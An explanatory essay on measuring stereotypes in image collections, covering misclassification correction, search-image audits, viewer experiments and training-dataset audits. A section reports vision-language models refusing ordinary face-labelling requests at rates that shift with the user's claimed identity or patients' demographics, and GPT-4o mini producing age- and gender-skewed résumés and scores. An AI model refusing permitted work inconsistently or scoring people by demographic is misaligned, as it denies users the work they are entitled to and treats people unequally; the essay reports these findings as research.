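Two rates are enough to work out how mislabelling changes a count of women and men. Sensitivity (Se) is the proportion of women the software labels as women, and specificity (Sp) is the proportion of men it labels as men.

Let *p* be the true share of women. Women with the correct label make up Se × *p* of all the faces. Men make up 1 − *p*, and the software mislabels a proportion 1 − Sp of them as women. The share of women that the software reports, *q*, is the sum of the two:

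*q* = Se·*p* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*)

Anyone who knows the error rates can rearrange this to recover the true share:

*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct for imperfect medical tests, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The formula fails when Se + Sp = 1, because the software is then equally likely to apply the label "woman" to a man or to a woman, so its labels contain no information about gender.

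Suppose women are 60% of the people in one collection and 40% in another, and the software labels 90% of women and 90% of men correctly in both. It will label 58% of the people in the first collection as women (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) and 42% in the second, so the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. When the error rates are the same in both collections, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, where Se and Sp are the shares of women and men labeled correctly. Here that factor is 0.8. As long as the software does better than chance, such errors can shrink a gap but can't create one.

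Labeling errors also weaken the associations that the software measures. In the invented archive, women appeared in home scenes at twice their overall rate (60% compared with 30%). With the same 90% accuracy, the software would report 58% and 34%, and the ratio would fall to about 1.7.

This protection applies only when both figures come from the same software. A census figure contains none of the software's errors, so comparing the software's figure with it can show a gap that doesn't exist. In a collection that was exactly half women, the 76% accurate model in Pew's example would underestimate the share of women by 16.5 points.

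The rule can also fail when a study analyses several variables together. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) warn in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that even random labelling errors can then exaggerate an effect. They tested a program that was 92% accurate at labelling online comments as toxic or not. Using its labels, they found a small link between toxicity and the number of likes a comment received, but the link disappeared when they used labels from people.

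### How differential error can invent a gap

Labelling error is differential when its rate differs between the groups or settings being compared. For example, women could be half of the people in a collection's photographs of kitchens and half of those in its photographs of offices, but the software could make different mistakes in each setting.

| Setting | True share of women | Se | Sp | Reported share of women |
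|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchens | 50% | 0.98 | 0.85 | 56.5% |
| Offices | 50% | 0.85 | 0.98 | 43.5% |

The software reports a 13-point gap between kitchens and offices in the share of women, which looks like a familiar stereotype. The usual checks would not reveal the problem, because the software is 91.5% accurate in both settings. If the collection has as many people in kitchens as in offices, its total count of women is also exactly right.

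A model can produce this pattern when it uses the setting or clothing to help guess a person's gender. If most of the kitchen pictures it was trained on showed women, an apron or a stove is useful evidence when a face is small or turned away. The model will then correctly label nearly all the women in kitchens but only some of the men. Relying on these cues can raise accuracy on ordinary pictures, which makes it hard to remove through training, but it is a serious fault in a tool for measuring stereotypes.

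Several tests suggest that models do rely on such clues. One model in Atabuzzaman and Thomas's study correctly labelled 69% of the women from tightly cropped faces, and 94% when the crop was looser. A looser crop can also show more of the hair and clothes, so the result doesn't prove that the model used the background. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Researchers inspected pictures that the software had labelled male or female but people had marked "unclear" or "mixed", and found that the software sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

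Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated pictures of people at work that showed no face and no other visible sign of gender. They made 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations and asked four models to guess female or male. All four answered "male" for every firefighter and construction worker and mostly "female" for makeup artists, so the setting was clearly affecting the answers.

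But the errors didn't always follow the stereotype. The models also answered "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. In a study of hair salons, this tendency would undercount women and make a real pattern look weaker. When the models could describe the pictures freely, three of them hardly ever mentioned gender, so much of the problem came from forcing them to choose. Researchers can avoid part of it by offering "unclear" as an answer.

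Marin-Llobet and colleagues also changed the colour of a single piece of clothing and measured how strongly one model's internal numbers were associated with words for women or men. Pink scrubs more than doubled a nurse's female score compared with blue ones, and a pink hat roughly halved a construction worker's male score. This is unusually clear evidence that clothing colour affected the scores, because nothing else in the picture was meant to change.

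### Correcting the count with hand labels

To correct the count, a researcher has coders label a random sample of people from each setting, then calculates Se and Sp separately for kitchens and offices. For kitchens, the formula gives (0.565 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.85 − 1), which is 0.415 / 0.83, or 50%. For offices, it also gives 50%, so the false gap disappears.

Mixing the two samples together would widen the false gap from 13 points to almost 16, even though the study would appear to have corrected for error. Se and Sp would both average 0.915, and the formula would change the reported shares to 57.8% for kitchens and 42.2% for offices.

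The samples also have to be fairly large. In this example, the corrected gap would have a margin of error of about six points either way with 100 women and 100 men from each setting, and about two points with 1,000 of each. Edwards and colleagues illustrate the problem with a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% of whom tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, mainly because the test had been checked on only 32 people without HIV.

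Race labels need even more checking, because with seven categories there are 42 ways to mistake one group for another.

The method assumes that the hand labels are right. Coders also see objects such as a stove or an apron, and may use them in the same way as the software. Hiding the background from coders would reduce this risk but make some people impossible to label.

Few researchers correct their results for classifier errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that had used classifiers on text, and found that 85% reported measures of accuracy but only one made such a correction. They are still optimistic, because in their simulations even a biased classifier was useful when they combined it with enough hand labels and a suitable correction.

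### When a model refuses to answer

Vision-language models sometimes refuse to label a person. Random refusals make the sample smaller but don't bias it. If a model refuses more often for one group, the missing labels can create a gap between groups that isn't in the collection. Suppose a collection has 500 women and 500 men, and a model refuses to label 10% of the women and 30% of the men. It will label 450 women and 350 men, so women will seem to be about 56% of the collection even if every label is correct.

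Luo and colleagues found that a model's refusal to label a face can depend on who the user claims to be. They gave GPT-4 with Vision the same 630 faces many times, changing only the race and gender that the user claimed in the prompt. When the user claimed to be transgender or non-binary, the model refused to label between 18% and 56% of the faces, far more than when the user claimed to be a woman or a man. Two researchers could therefore get different amounts of data from the same collection, though this doesn't show that the model refused more often for some of the people pictured than for others.

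The user's claimed identity also affected the model's answers about emotion. When the user claimed to be a white man, the model labelled 59% of the pictures of women "happy", compared with 13% when the user gave no identity. Part of that difference probably comes from missing answers, because the seven possible emotions added up to only 48% when the user gave no identity.

That model is old, but newer ones still refuse inconsistently. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers asked GPT and Gemini models to edit photographs of people to match a stated identity. GPT refused 17% to 30% of the requests, depending on the set of photographs, while Gemini refused almost none. Both usually refused to judge sexual orientation from a face.

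*Hearsay* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini models were asked to diagnose patients from medical images that weren't attached. The models should have refused, but in six of the nine combinations of model and image type, the refusal rate depended on the patient demographics given in the prompt. It isn't clear whether the same models would also refuse at different rates for different groups when labelling faces in an archive, so a researcher has to check.

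The check is simple because a refused picture, unlike a person who declines a survey, is still available to the researcher. Coders can label a sample of the refused pictures by hand, and the researcher can add the resulting estimates to the total. A researcher who drops the refused pictures assumes that they contain the same mix of people as the rest.

### The dispute over gender and race labels

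All these tests count a label as correct if it matches what people see. Some critics reject that standard. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes argued that gender-recognition software treats gender as one of two fixed categories visible in a person's appearance. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023) reports that Morgan Scheuerman and colleagues found that such software performs worse on transgender people and cannot recognise non-binary people. *Facing Identity* (2024) notes that their work also showed that the software's label often didn't match how people identified themselves, which could cause distress.

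The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) argues that gender-recognition tools can spread harmful stereotypes however accurate they are, partly because they treat gender as the same across times and cultures. *Facing Identity* describes how the app Giggle used facial recognition to check that users were women before letting them in. An error there excludes a real person, which is far more serious than a wrong entry in a table.

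The main defense of labeling people by appearance is that stereotypes depend on perceived categories. A magazine reader doesn't know how the people pictured identify, and forms an impression from their appearance. Schwemmer and colleagues accept that an observer's label is a poor measure of identity, but argue that it can be a good measure of the stereotypes attached to appearance.

In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) think both sides are partly right. They argue that predicting someone's gender is always illegitimate to some degree, because it restricts people's freedom to determine their own gender. But they think predicted labels can validly measure how a collection treats women compared with men, as long as researchers use them only to describe groups. They would allow this only when it helps to fight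 discrimination and no other reasonable method would work. One alternative is to use the pronouns in online biographies, as AlDahoul and colleagues did for actors, but this does not work for unnamed people in old photographs.

Race labels raise a similar issue. Dong and Wang cite Hanna and colleagues, who argue that the right measure of race depends on the research question. Perceived race matters in a study of racial profiling, because police officers act on appearance, while public health statistics need self-reported race.

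This reply works for a count of how women and men appear to viewers, but it leaves out people who fit neither category. A table with two columns can't show whether a newspaper mocks non-binary people or never pictures them. Dong and Wang acknowledge this and call for methods that can measure discrimination against people who depart from gender norms as well as discrimination against women.

A classifier reproduces the judgments of the people who labelled its training pictures, and they may see a face differently from a reader in 1925 or in another country. People can also later use a tool built to count faces in an archive to sort individuals, whatever its makers intended.

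Labeling errors can also make a collection seem more stereotypical than it is. Software that relies on typical appearance is most likely to mislabel people who look untypical, such as the short-haired women in the 2018 test. If it labels a short-haired woman in a hard hat as a man, the count of women on building sites will be too low. Coders should therefore check extra pictures from settings where a group seems rare, since a few mistakes there can remove most of the exceptions to the stereotype.

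## Online images compared with census figures, and experiments on viewers

Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), compared Google's pictures for 45 occupations with US employment figures. They found that the pictures slightly exaggerated many jobs' gender stereotypes, and that the pictures for a job in which women held half the posts would show about 45% women. When they changed the mix of women and men in the search results, viewers' estimates of the real mix shifted by about 7% on average.

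Other researchers have since repeated both steps with many more pictures. Unlike a count within a single archive, a comparison with outside employment figures can reveal distortion, meaning that the pictures differ from measured facts.

### Women and men in Google Images

In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues expanded from 45 occupations to 3,495 social categories from WordNet, a database of English words. The categories include occupations such as doctor and carpenter, and general roles such as neighbour and friend. In August 2020 the researchers collected the top 100 Google images for each category. They used servers in New York and new accounts with no search history, and got similar results from five other cities, including Amsterdam and Bangalore.

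Software cropped the faces, and 6,392 human coders labelled them. Three coders labelled each face, and the researchers used the majority label. All three agreed on 91% of the faces. Coders could also choose "non-binary", but the researchers left out those answers, which made up only about 2% of the total.

Each category's score is men's share of the faces minus women's share. It runs from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), and 0 is an even split. The average score was 0.14, so on average 57% of a category's faces were men's.

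The researchers also measured gender associations in text, using a model trained on more than 100 billion words from Google News. For each category, they calculated how much closer its embedding was to the embeddings of words such as "he" and "man" than to those of words such as "she" and "woman". The average for text was 0.03, a skew toward men, and they describe the male skew in images as more than four times stronger.

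That ratio is hard to interpret because the two scores measure different things. The picture score is a difference between two shares of faces. The text score is a difference between distances, and it originally ran only from −0.42 for "chairwoman" to 0.33 for "guy". The researchers stretched it to run from −1 to 1, multiplying the female scores by about 2.4 and the male scores by about 3. If anything, this made the text look more male, so it can't explain why the pictures looked even more male. A simpler comparison is the share of categories that leaned male, which was 62% in the pictures and 56% in the text. Stretching doesn't affect these shares because it never changes a score's sign.

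For 685 occupations, the researchers could compare the pictures with US employment figures for 2019.

| Source | Average score | Men's share in the average occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Google Images | 0.15 | 57.5% |
| US employment figures | 0.08 | 54% |
| Google News text | 0.00 | (not a share) |

The pictures therefore understate women's share by 3.5 percentage points. Among 20 faces for one occupation, the gap amounts to less than one woman on average, so a viewer could hardly notice it without counting across hundreds of occupations. The average weights rare and common occupations equally, but the findings also held when the researchers accounted for how often Americans search for each category.

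The result is close to the five-point gap that Kay and colleagues estimated from searches in 2013. Pew Research Center (2018) used machine vision to label its pictures and also found men overrepresented in the results for most of the jobs it examined. Three teams that labelled pictures in different ways found a gap in the same direction, so labelling errors probably don't explain all of it.

When Guilbeault and colleagues replaced the human labels with those of an automatic classifier, women appeared more underrepresented. Had they relied on the classifier alone, they would have attributed some of its errors to Google. The replication files that Guilbeault posted online include the classifier's labels for both cropped and uncropped pictures, so other researchers can compare them with the human labels.

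The pictures were also slightly more male than people expected. Another 2,500 people said which gender they expected in each category. On the same scale, the pictures were 0.025 more male than their answers, and the text was 0.084 less male. So the pictures were closer than the text to what people already believed, a less alarming result than the comparison between pictures and text suggests.

None of this shows that Google's ranking adds to the imbalance. To measure that, a researcher would have to compare the search results with all the pictures Google could have shown. The pictures in the results came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock photo sites. The people who run those sites may have chosen mostly pictures of men before Google ranked anything.

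### Searching for pictures and searching for text

In March 2022 the same researchers tested whether searching for pictures affects beliefs. They randomly assigned participants from a nationally representative US sample to three groups, and 423 people completed the task. One group used Google Images to find a picture of each occupation, and another used Google News to find a written description. The control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars.

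Each person did this 22 times, for occupations drawn at random from a list of 54 in science, technology and the arts. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male. The main outcome was the strength of the association regardless of direction, so ratings of −0.5 and 0.5 both count as 0.5.

Associations were 0.06 stronger in the picture group than in either of the other groups. The text and control groups differed by only 0.001. For "model", the average rating was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group. Because the researchers assigned participants to groups at random, the pictures are the most likely cause of the difference.

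The experiment supports the claim that pictures strengthen gender associations, though an effect of 0.06 is small on a scale from 0 to 1. The strength score alone can't show whether pictures make people's beliefs less accurate. For example, most fashion models may well be women, and if so, a rating further towards female could be more accurate.

Guilbeault and colleagues also argue that pictures have a stronger effect than text even when the text mentions gender. The ratings of people who uploaded a picture of a woman or man had an average strength of 0.41, compared with 0.35 for people who uploaded a description with a gendered name or pronoun. This evidence is weaker because participants chose what to upload. Someone who already thinks of nurses as women may be more likely to pick a description that says "she".

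Finally, participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they pair words for men with science and words for women with the liberal arts. The picture group showed a stronger association than the control group, and the difference was still there three days later. But the difference between the picture and text groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). Psychologists disagree about how reliable such tests are, and the researchers call these results suggestive.

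### Age as a test of distortion

The shares of men and women in images are fairly easy to compare with official figures, but most traits in a stereotype aren't. To test whether pictures make women look less competent than they are, a researcher would first need an agreed measure of competence. Some stereotypes also contain a value judgement, such as the belief that one group is superior, which no measurement could confirm.

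Age is a firmer test because it is measured in years and can be calculated from a date of birth and a dated photograph. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied age in nearly 1.4 million images and videos. They combined the Google pictures from the earlier study with collections from Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women were younger than men on average in every collection.

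| Pictures | Year of the collection | Source of the ages | Women younger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Images, social categories | 2020 | Human coders | 0.37 of an age band |
| Wikipedia, social categories | 2021 | Human coders | 0.71 of an age band |
| IMDb, celebrities | 2018 | Dates of birth | 6.5 years |
| Wikipedia, celebrities | 2018 | Dates of birth | 3.27 years |
| Google Images, celebrities | 2014 | Dates of birth | 5.35 years |
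| Faces from across the web | 2017 | Software | 5.12 years |

The coders sorted faces into seven age bands, such as 18–24, 25–34 and 35–54. The bands have different widths, so 0.37 of a band can't be converted exactly into years. It would be about three years between the midpoints of the 18–24 and 25–34 bands, and about five and a half between the midpoints of the 25–34 and 35–54 bands.

Coders judge age from appearance, which make-up and photo filters can change. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) mentions research in which beauty filters made people look 5.87 years younger on average. If women used filters more than men, coders would see an age gap even between women and men of the same age. Guilbeault and colleagues tested their coders on faces of known age and found no such bias.

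The celebrity pictures are a stronger check because nobody had to guess ages. They rule out coders' impressions as the sole cause of the age gap, but they don't show distortion. The actresses in the pictures really were younger than the actors, as AlDahoul and colleagues also found when they compared film casts. Film studios' preference for younger women could produce the gap even if the websites chose photographs without regard to age.

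A pattern in language suggests that appearance isn't the only cause. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model trained on web text, categories more closely associated with men also tended to be more closely associated with older age (r = 0.87). In June 2024, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for applicants with female or male names. On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men and had almost a year less experience. The model then scored the résumés, giving older men the highest scores but rating young women above young men.

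Many of the study's picture collections are old, including Google pictures of celebrities from 2004 to 2013, news photographs from a 2008 collection, and YouTube faces from 2011. They show that the age gap was widespread and lasted for years, but they provide little evidence of what a search would return in 2026.

### Ages in five industries

To test for distortion, Guilbeault and colleagues needed the ages of real workers. Women and men in the American workforce show no clear age differences, and occupations with more women don't have younger workers. Official figures that combine age and gender were available only for five broad industries, so they matched 867 categories to census occupations and averaged the apparent ages within each industry.

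Men looked older than women in Google's pictures for all five industries. In the employment figures for 2019 to 2023, women were older than men every year in sales, services, and production and transportation, and in two of the years in natural resources and construction. In management, the age gap was larger in the pictures than in any year of the employment figures.

The reversals are the study's best evidence of distortion, because photographers and editors could not produce them just by copying each industry's age pattern. But the two sets of averages aren't quite comparable, since the image averages give each occupation equal weight and the official ones count individual workers.

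Suppose an industry has two jobs with equal numbers of workers. Everyone in the first job is 30 and 80% are men, while everyone in the second is 50 and 80% are women. Women and men are the same age within each job, but across the industry women average 46 and men average 34. Accurate pictures of each job would show no age gap, even though women in the industry are 12 years older on average.

Part of the difference between Google Images and the official figures could arise because women and men are spread differently across jobs. This probably isn't the whole explanation. If it were, accurate pictures would show no age gap within jobs, but men looked older in Google's pictures. Ages for women and men in each occupation would settle the question.

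### An experiment on estimated ages

In November 2023 the researchers ran a second experiment, which 459 people completed. As before, they randomly assigned participants to search Google Images for either occupations or unrelated things, and gave each person 22 of the 54 occupations. Those who searched for occupations uploaded a picture of someone in each one, labelled the person's gender and estimated the average age of people who do that job. The control group estimated the average age without having searched for the occupation.

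People who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an occupation's average age to be 5.46 years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man did. The expert who mentioned beauty filters to Science Media Centre Spain took this to mean that the study "causally demonstrates" that Google image searches widen the perceived age gap by 5.46 years.

That is a misreading, because participants chose their own pictures. Someone who already believes that professional dancers are young may be more likely to choose a picture of a young woman to represent them. The same 5.46 years could therefore appear even if looking at the pictures had changed nobody's mind.

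The researchers assigned at random only whether someone searched for occupations at all. The table sets out what this means for each figure.

| Comparison | Difference in estimated age | Assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded a woman's picture, compared with a man's | 5.46 years lower | No |
| Uploaded a woman's picture, compared with the control group | 1.75 years lower | The group, but not the picture |
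| Uploaded a man's picture, compared with the control group | 0.64 years higher | The group, but not the picture |

Even the comparisons with the control group are only partly randomized, because they split the picture group by what people chose. The two differences add up to 2.39 years, less than half of 5.46, and the article doesn't reconcile the figures.

A fully randomised comparison would include everyone in both groups, whichever picture they chose. If half the uploads had shown women, the figures in the table imply that the picture group's estimates would have been about half a year lower overall. That difference would be an effect of searching for pictures, but it wouldn't show whether pictures of women and men had different effects.

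Guilbeault and colleagues tried to account for participants' existing beliefs. In the control group, participants gave estimates 2.15 years lower for occupations they associated with women. In the picture group, the difference between women's and men's pictures was 0.84 years larger than in the control group. This 0.84-year figure is probably a better guide to the effect of the search than 5.46 years, although it still compares a belief in one group with a choice of picture in the other.

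Researchers could find out by choosing at random which picture each person sees. Kay and colleagues had already done something similar when they changed the mix of women and men in search results.

The researchers also report a preference for hiring younger women and older men. Participants in the control group gave higher ideal hiring ages for occupations they associated more with men (r = 0.58). But they gave one ideal age for each occupation, not separate ages for women and men. The 54 occupations included fashion model and professional dancer as well as chief executive and professor. People may want younger dancers than chief executives without preferring a younger woman to an older woman for either job.

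### Weak links and very small p-values

Guilbeault and colleagues write that the age gap is "the starkest" for occupations with higher status and earnings, but the correlations behind this claim are very weak. A correlation, *r*, ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.

| The age gap in Google's pictures compared with | *r* | Variation accounted for |
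|---|---|---|
| Perceived status of the occupation | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| Official measure of prestige | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Median earnings | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Pay gap between men and women | 0.04 | 0.2% |

An occupation's pay would therefore barely help predict whether the men in its pictures look older than the women.

The p-value for perceived status is nevertheless 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this large if there were no real relationship, and it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Suppose women in one collection are on average 0.3 years (less than four months) younger than men, and ages in both groups have a standard deviation of 15 years. With 100 faces in each group, this difference would be indistinguishable from chance. With 100,000 in each, the same difference would give a p-value below 0.00001. The figure 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ recurs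 throughout the paper, probably because R, a common statistics program, reports any smaller p-value as below that number.

The amount of data can also be smaller than it looks. The test for perceived status covers 867 occupations, but its result is consistent with a calculation that used about 20,000 data points, the number of ratings 1,002 people would produce if each rated 20 occupations. Many of those ratings concern the same occupation and therefore the same pictures. If each occupation counted once, *r* = 0.08 would give a p-value of about 0.02.

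The earnings and pay-gap tests have a similar weakness because they compare the same pictures with employment figures from each year between 2015 and 2022, which produces 4,444 comparisons from about 750 occupations. If each occupation were counted once, the pay gap's correlation of 0.04 could easily be due to chance, so this link is the least convincing of the four. The earnings link would probably still be distinguishable from chance, but weak.

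The celebrity photographs also show the same people many times. The 149,889 pictures from Google cover fewer than 2,000 celebrities, with about 80 pictures of each. Here the effect is large enough to matter, since an age difference of more than five years is easy to see.

### Google's pictures of Holocaust victims

*Invisible in Search?* shows the same problem in a smaller audit, and how hard it is to interpret a share without a suitable baseline. The researchers collected 4,381 images by searching for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" from 35 locations, mostly in local languages. They expected Google's results to emphasise women and children because memorials and news photographs have often done so.

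Women were about 40% of the people in the Google results, and 14.4% of the people looked under 18. The researchers describe the results as male-dominated, which is true compared with an equal split. To know whether Google underrepresents women among the victims, they would need the gender balance of the victims, or at least of the surviving photographs. They also didn't check which people were victims. Some pictures may show perpetrators, or politicians at memorial ceremonies, and many of those would be men.

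They also conclude that Google mainly shows victims as older men, although the average estimated age was 28. The software classed about 20% of the women and girls as minors, compared with 10% of the men and boys. Schwemmer and colleagues found mistakes about adult women's ages in Amazon's labels, so researchers should check the ages by hand before attributing this difference to the pictures.

Most of the researchers' predictions were wrong. Countries with more gender equality didn't have a larger share of women in their results, and countries with more Holocaust memorials didn't have fewer pictures of atrocities. About 76% of the results showed people in the context of atrocity, such as a camp or a deportation, while the researchers had expected fewer than half.

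The prediction that women would look happier was partly correct. Their average happiness score was 12.5, compared with 8.4 for men (p < 0.001). The standardised difference, *d*, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary), was only 0.16. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would score higher than a randomly chosen man about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

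The audit also found that countries that had lost more people in the Holocaust had a smaller share of pictures with people in them (*r* = −0.41, p = 0.015). This correlation accounts for 17% of the variation between countries, far more than any of the links between age gaps and status or pay, though its p-value is much higher. With only 35 countries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.65 and −0.09. The researchers had predicted the opposite, so another audit should confirm the result before anyone tries to explain it.

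### Members of parliament in 56 countries

*The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2026) had a baseline that was easier to find, because parliaments publish how many of their members are women. In August 2023 the researchers searched Google Images for 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries. They typed the chamber's name and the word "person" in the country's main language, since a word such as "politician" has a grammatical gender in many languages. Amazon's Rekognition then labelled 58,343 people in 6,363 images.

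On average, women made up 29.2% of the people in pictures for lower or single chambers and 28.1% for upper chambers. Both figures are far below half but slightly above women's 26.7% share of parliamentary seats worldwide. Compared with each chamber's actual membership, the pictures showed too few women for 20 chambers and too many for 21. For the other 43, the difference was not statistically significant. The US Senate was among the chambers with too few women pictured, at 5.8 percentage points below women's actual share of its seats.

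In an earlier version of the study, *Finding the white male*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2024) wrote that search engines underrepresent and misrepresent women. In the published version, Rohrbach and colleagues instead conclude that women fall short of an equal split but that, on average, Google accurately mirrors the real membership of parliament. The later conclusion is better supported, and the pictures for most of these chambers are weak evidence that Google makes politics look more male than it is.

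However, this match holds only on average. In a second audit in March 2024, covering 152,098 images from searches about 11 countries, each extra percentage point of women in a parliament was associated with only half a point more women in its pictures. If one parliament had 40% women and another 20%, the share of women in their pictures would differ by about 10 points instead of 20.

Labelling errors can shrink differences in this way, but the software would have to mislabel about a quarter of women and a quarter of men to halve them, and it probably isn't that inaccurate. Another possible reason is that many of the people pictured aren't members of the parliament, in which case their gender balance wouldn't necessarily follow its membership.

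Rohrbach and colleagues also tested the effect on viewers, and unlike the experiment on ages, they assigned the pictures at random. They showed 607 people in the United States and Britain a screenshot that looked like Google results for their own country's lower chamber. Women made up half the people in one version and one in ten in the other. Participants looked at it for at least 20 seconds and then estimated women's real share of the chamber.

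Those who had seen mostly men underestimated it by 10.9 percentage points on average, while the average estimate among those who had seen the balanced page was off by only 0.09 points. The standardised difference was 0.93, nearly six times the happiness difference in the Holocaust audit. In a second experiment with 781 Americans, the effect for women was similar, and pages with few non-white politicians lowered estimates of their share by about 11 points.

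This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the 5.46-year difference, and clearer evidence of inaccurate beliefs than the experiments on occupations. AlDahoul and colleagues' experiment with film posters also changed people's estimates, but had no real figures to compare them with. Still, a participant shown a page of results for the House of Representatives has good reason to treat it as information about the House. Much of the change may be a sensible response to misleading evidence, and might disappear once the person saw the correct figure.

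The researchers also examined whether these beliefs affect politics. They estimate that, by lowering people's idea of how many women sit in parliament, the male-dominated page reduced their ratings of women's chances of winning elections by 0.17 points on a scale from −5 to 5. This is a very small effect, and the calculation assumes that nothing else influences both beliefs. People pessimistic about women's prospects in general, for example, might give low answers to both questions.

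The pages were also much more extreme than ordinary search results. Women were 10% of the people in the male-dominated version, compared with about 29% in the real results for lower chambers. To learn how everyday searches affect viewers, researchers would need to show people the pages Google returns, including those for chambers such as the US Senate, where the shortfall was about six points.

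## Audits of the image datasets used to train AI

Developers train AI models on far more pictures than anyone could look at. LAION-400M, a public dataset, contains 400 million pictures with captions from the web. Someone who looked at one picture a second, day and night, would need more than 12 years to see them all.

A model can learn stereotypes from captioned images without anyone intending it. For example, if most pictures with "nurse" in the caption show women, associating the word with women helps a model such as CLIP match pictures with their captions. Auditors therefore use software to find out what a dataset contains, ideally before anyone trains a model on it.

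### Tiny Images and ImageNet

The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images, a 2006 dataset, copied more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet and used a program to download pictures for each one from search engines, according to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*. Some of the nouns were slurs, and Prabhu and Birhane (2020) drew attention to them in *Large Datasets*. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with the N-word. Other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". The makers, from MIT and New York University, took the dataset offline in 2020 and asked other researchers to delete their copies.

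The dataset's makers said in a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020) that it was too large, and its pictures too small at 32 by 32 pixels, for people to check reliably by eye. The labels were much easier to check, since one person spending five seconds on each of the 53,000 nouns would finish in about 74 hours. Antonio Torralba, one of the makers, accepted that they should have screened the labels by hand, according to Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist sexist vulgar labels*.

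Prabhu and Birhane also audited a subset of ImageNet, about 1.2 million pictures that researchers have long used to train and test classifiers. Their face-analysis software labelled 73,746 people as men and 26,840 as women, so about 27% were women. It estimated an average age of about 26 for the women and 33 for the men.

In an earlier audit, published in 2019, Dulhanty and Wong used different software on nearly the same pictures and put women's share at 41.6%. Most of the 15-point difference between the two audits must come from the software, so neither figure reliably measures how far women are underrepresented in ImageNet.

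Some of the worst problems in a dataset are too rare to noticeably change overall percentages. Prabhu and Birhane used software to narrow their search, then checked the remaining pictures by hand and found 62 that they classed as misogynistic, including photographs taken up women's skirts. Nobody had asked the women in such pictures for permission to use them, and Prabhu and Birhane could easily identify some of the women, including teachers and medical professionals, with a face-search engine.

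ImageNet's creators judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories for people to be potentially offensive. The online artwork ImageNet Roulette brought this problem to public attention in 2019. Prabhu and Birhane proposed that anyone who releases a dataset should publish an "audit card" with it, describing how they collected the pictures and what is wrong with them.

### Objects, people and places

Wang and colleagues built REVISE, a tool that checks a dataset's objects, people and geography. For objects, it measures how often each one appears, how large it is and what surrounds it. In COCO, a widely used dataset of everyday scenes, people appear in 55% of the pictures with cake but only 15% of those with broccoli. Few people would notice this difference, and it is probably harmless.

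The checks on people showed more serious differences, which a count of faces would have missed. Men in COCO took up about 27% of the picture on average, compared with 14% for women, and men were closer to the centre. People with darker skin tended to appear smaller and further from the centre than people with lighter skin.

The gender labels in COCO came from captions written by people, who often guessed. When a person was too small to identify, or software could find no face, the label was "male" 77% of the time. Labeling so many small figures as male would tend to lower the average size of men in the images, so it can't easily explain why they appear larger.

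REVISE also measures how close people are to objects. In Open Images, women and men appeared with organs (the musical instrument) at similar rates, but the men were usually playing while the women were often just nearby. The tool divides the distance between person and object by the square root of the product of their areas, which roughly corrects for how far both are from the camera. When Wang and colleagues tested this measure on six kinds of object, it distinguished people using the object from people merely near it with 67% to 88% accuracy.

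For geography, they examined YFCC100M, a dataset of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. It covers 196 countries, and they estimate that visitors took most of the pictures in about 47% of those countries. The tool found no notable difference between visitors and residents in how stereotypically they photographed a country. The tag "mosque" was 30 times as common in pictures from Iran as in those from other countries. Iran may simply have more mosques, but the dataset can't confirm this or rule it out.

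### Pictures from poorer homes

Where pictures come from can affect what a model recognises. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six object-recognition systems, including Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's, on photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. The photographs came from Dollar Street, a project that records each family's income. Each system made five guesses per photograph, and people judged whether any guess was right.

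All six systems did worse on pictures from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households earning less than $50 a month than for those earning more than $3,500. It was roughly 15 to 20 percentage points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. The systems labeled a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as foods such as bread and cheese.

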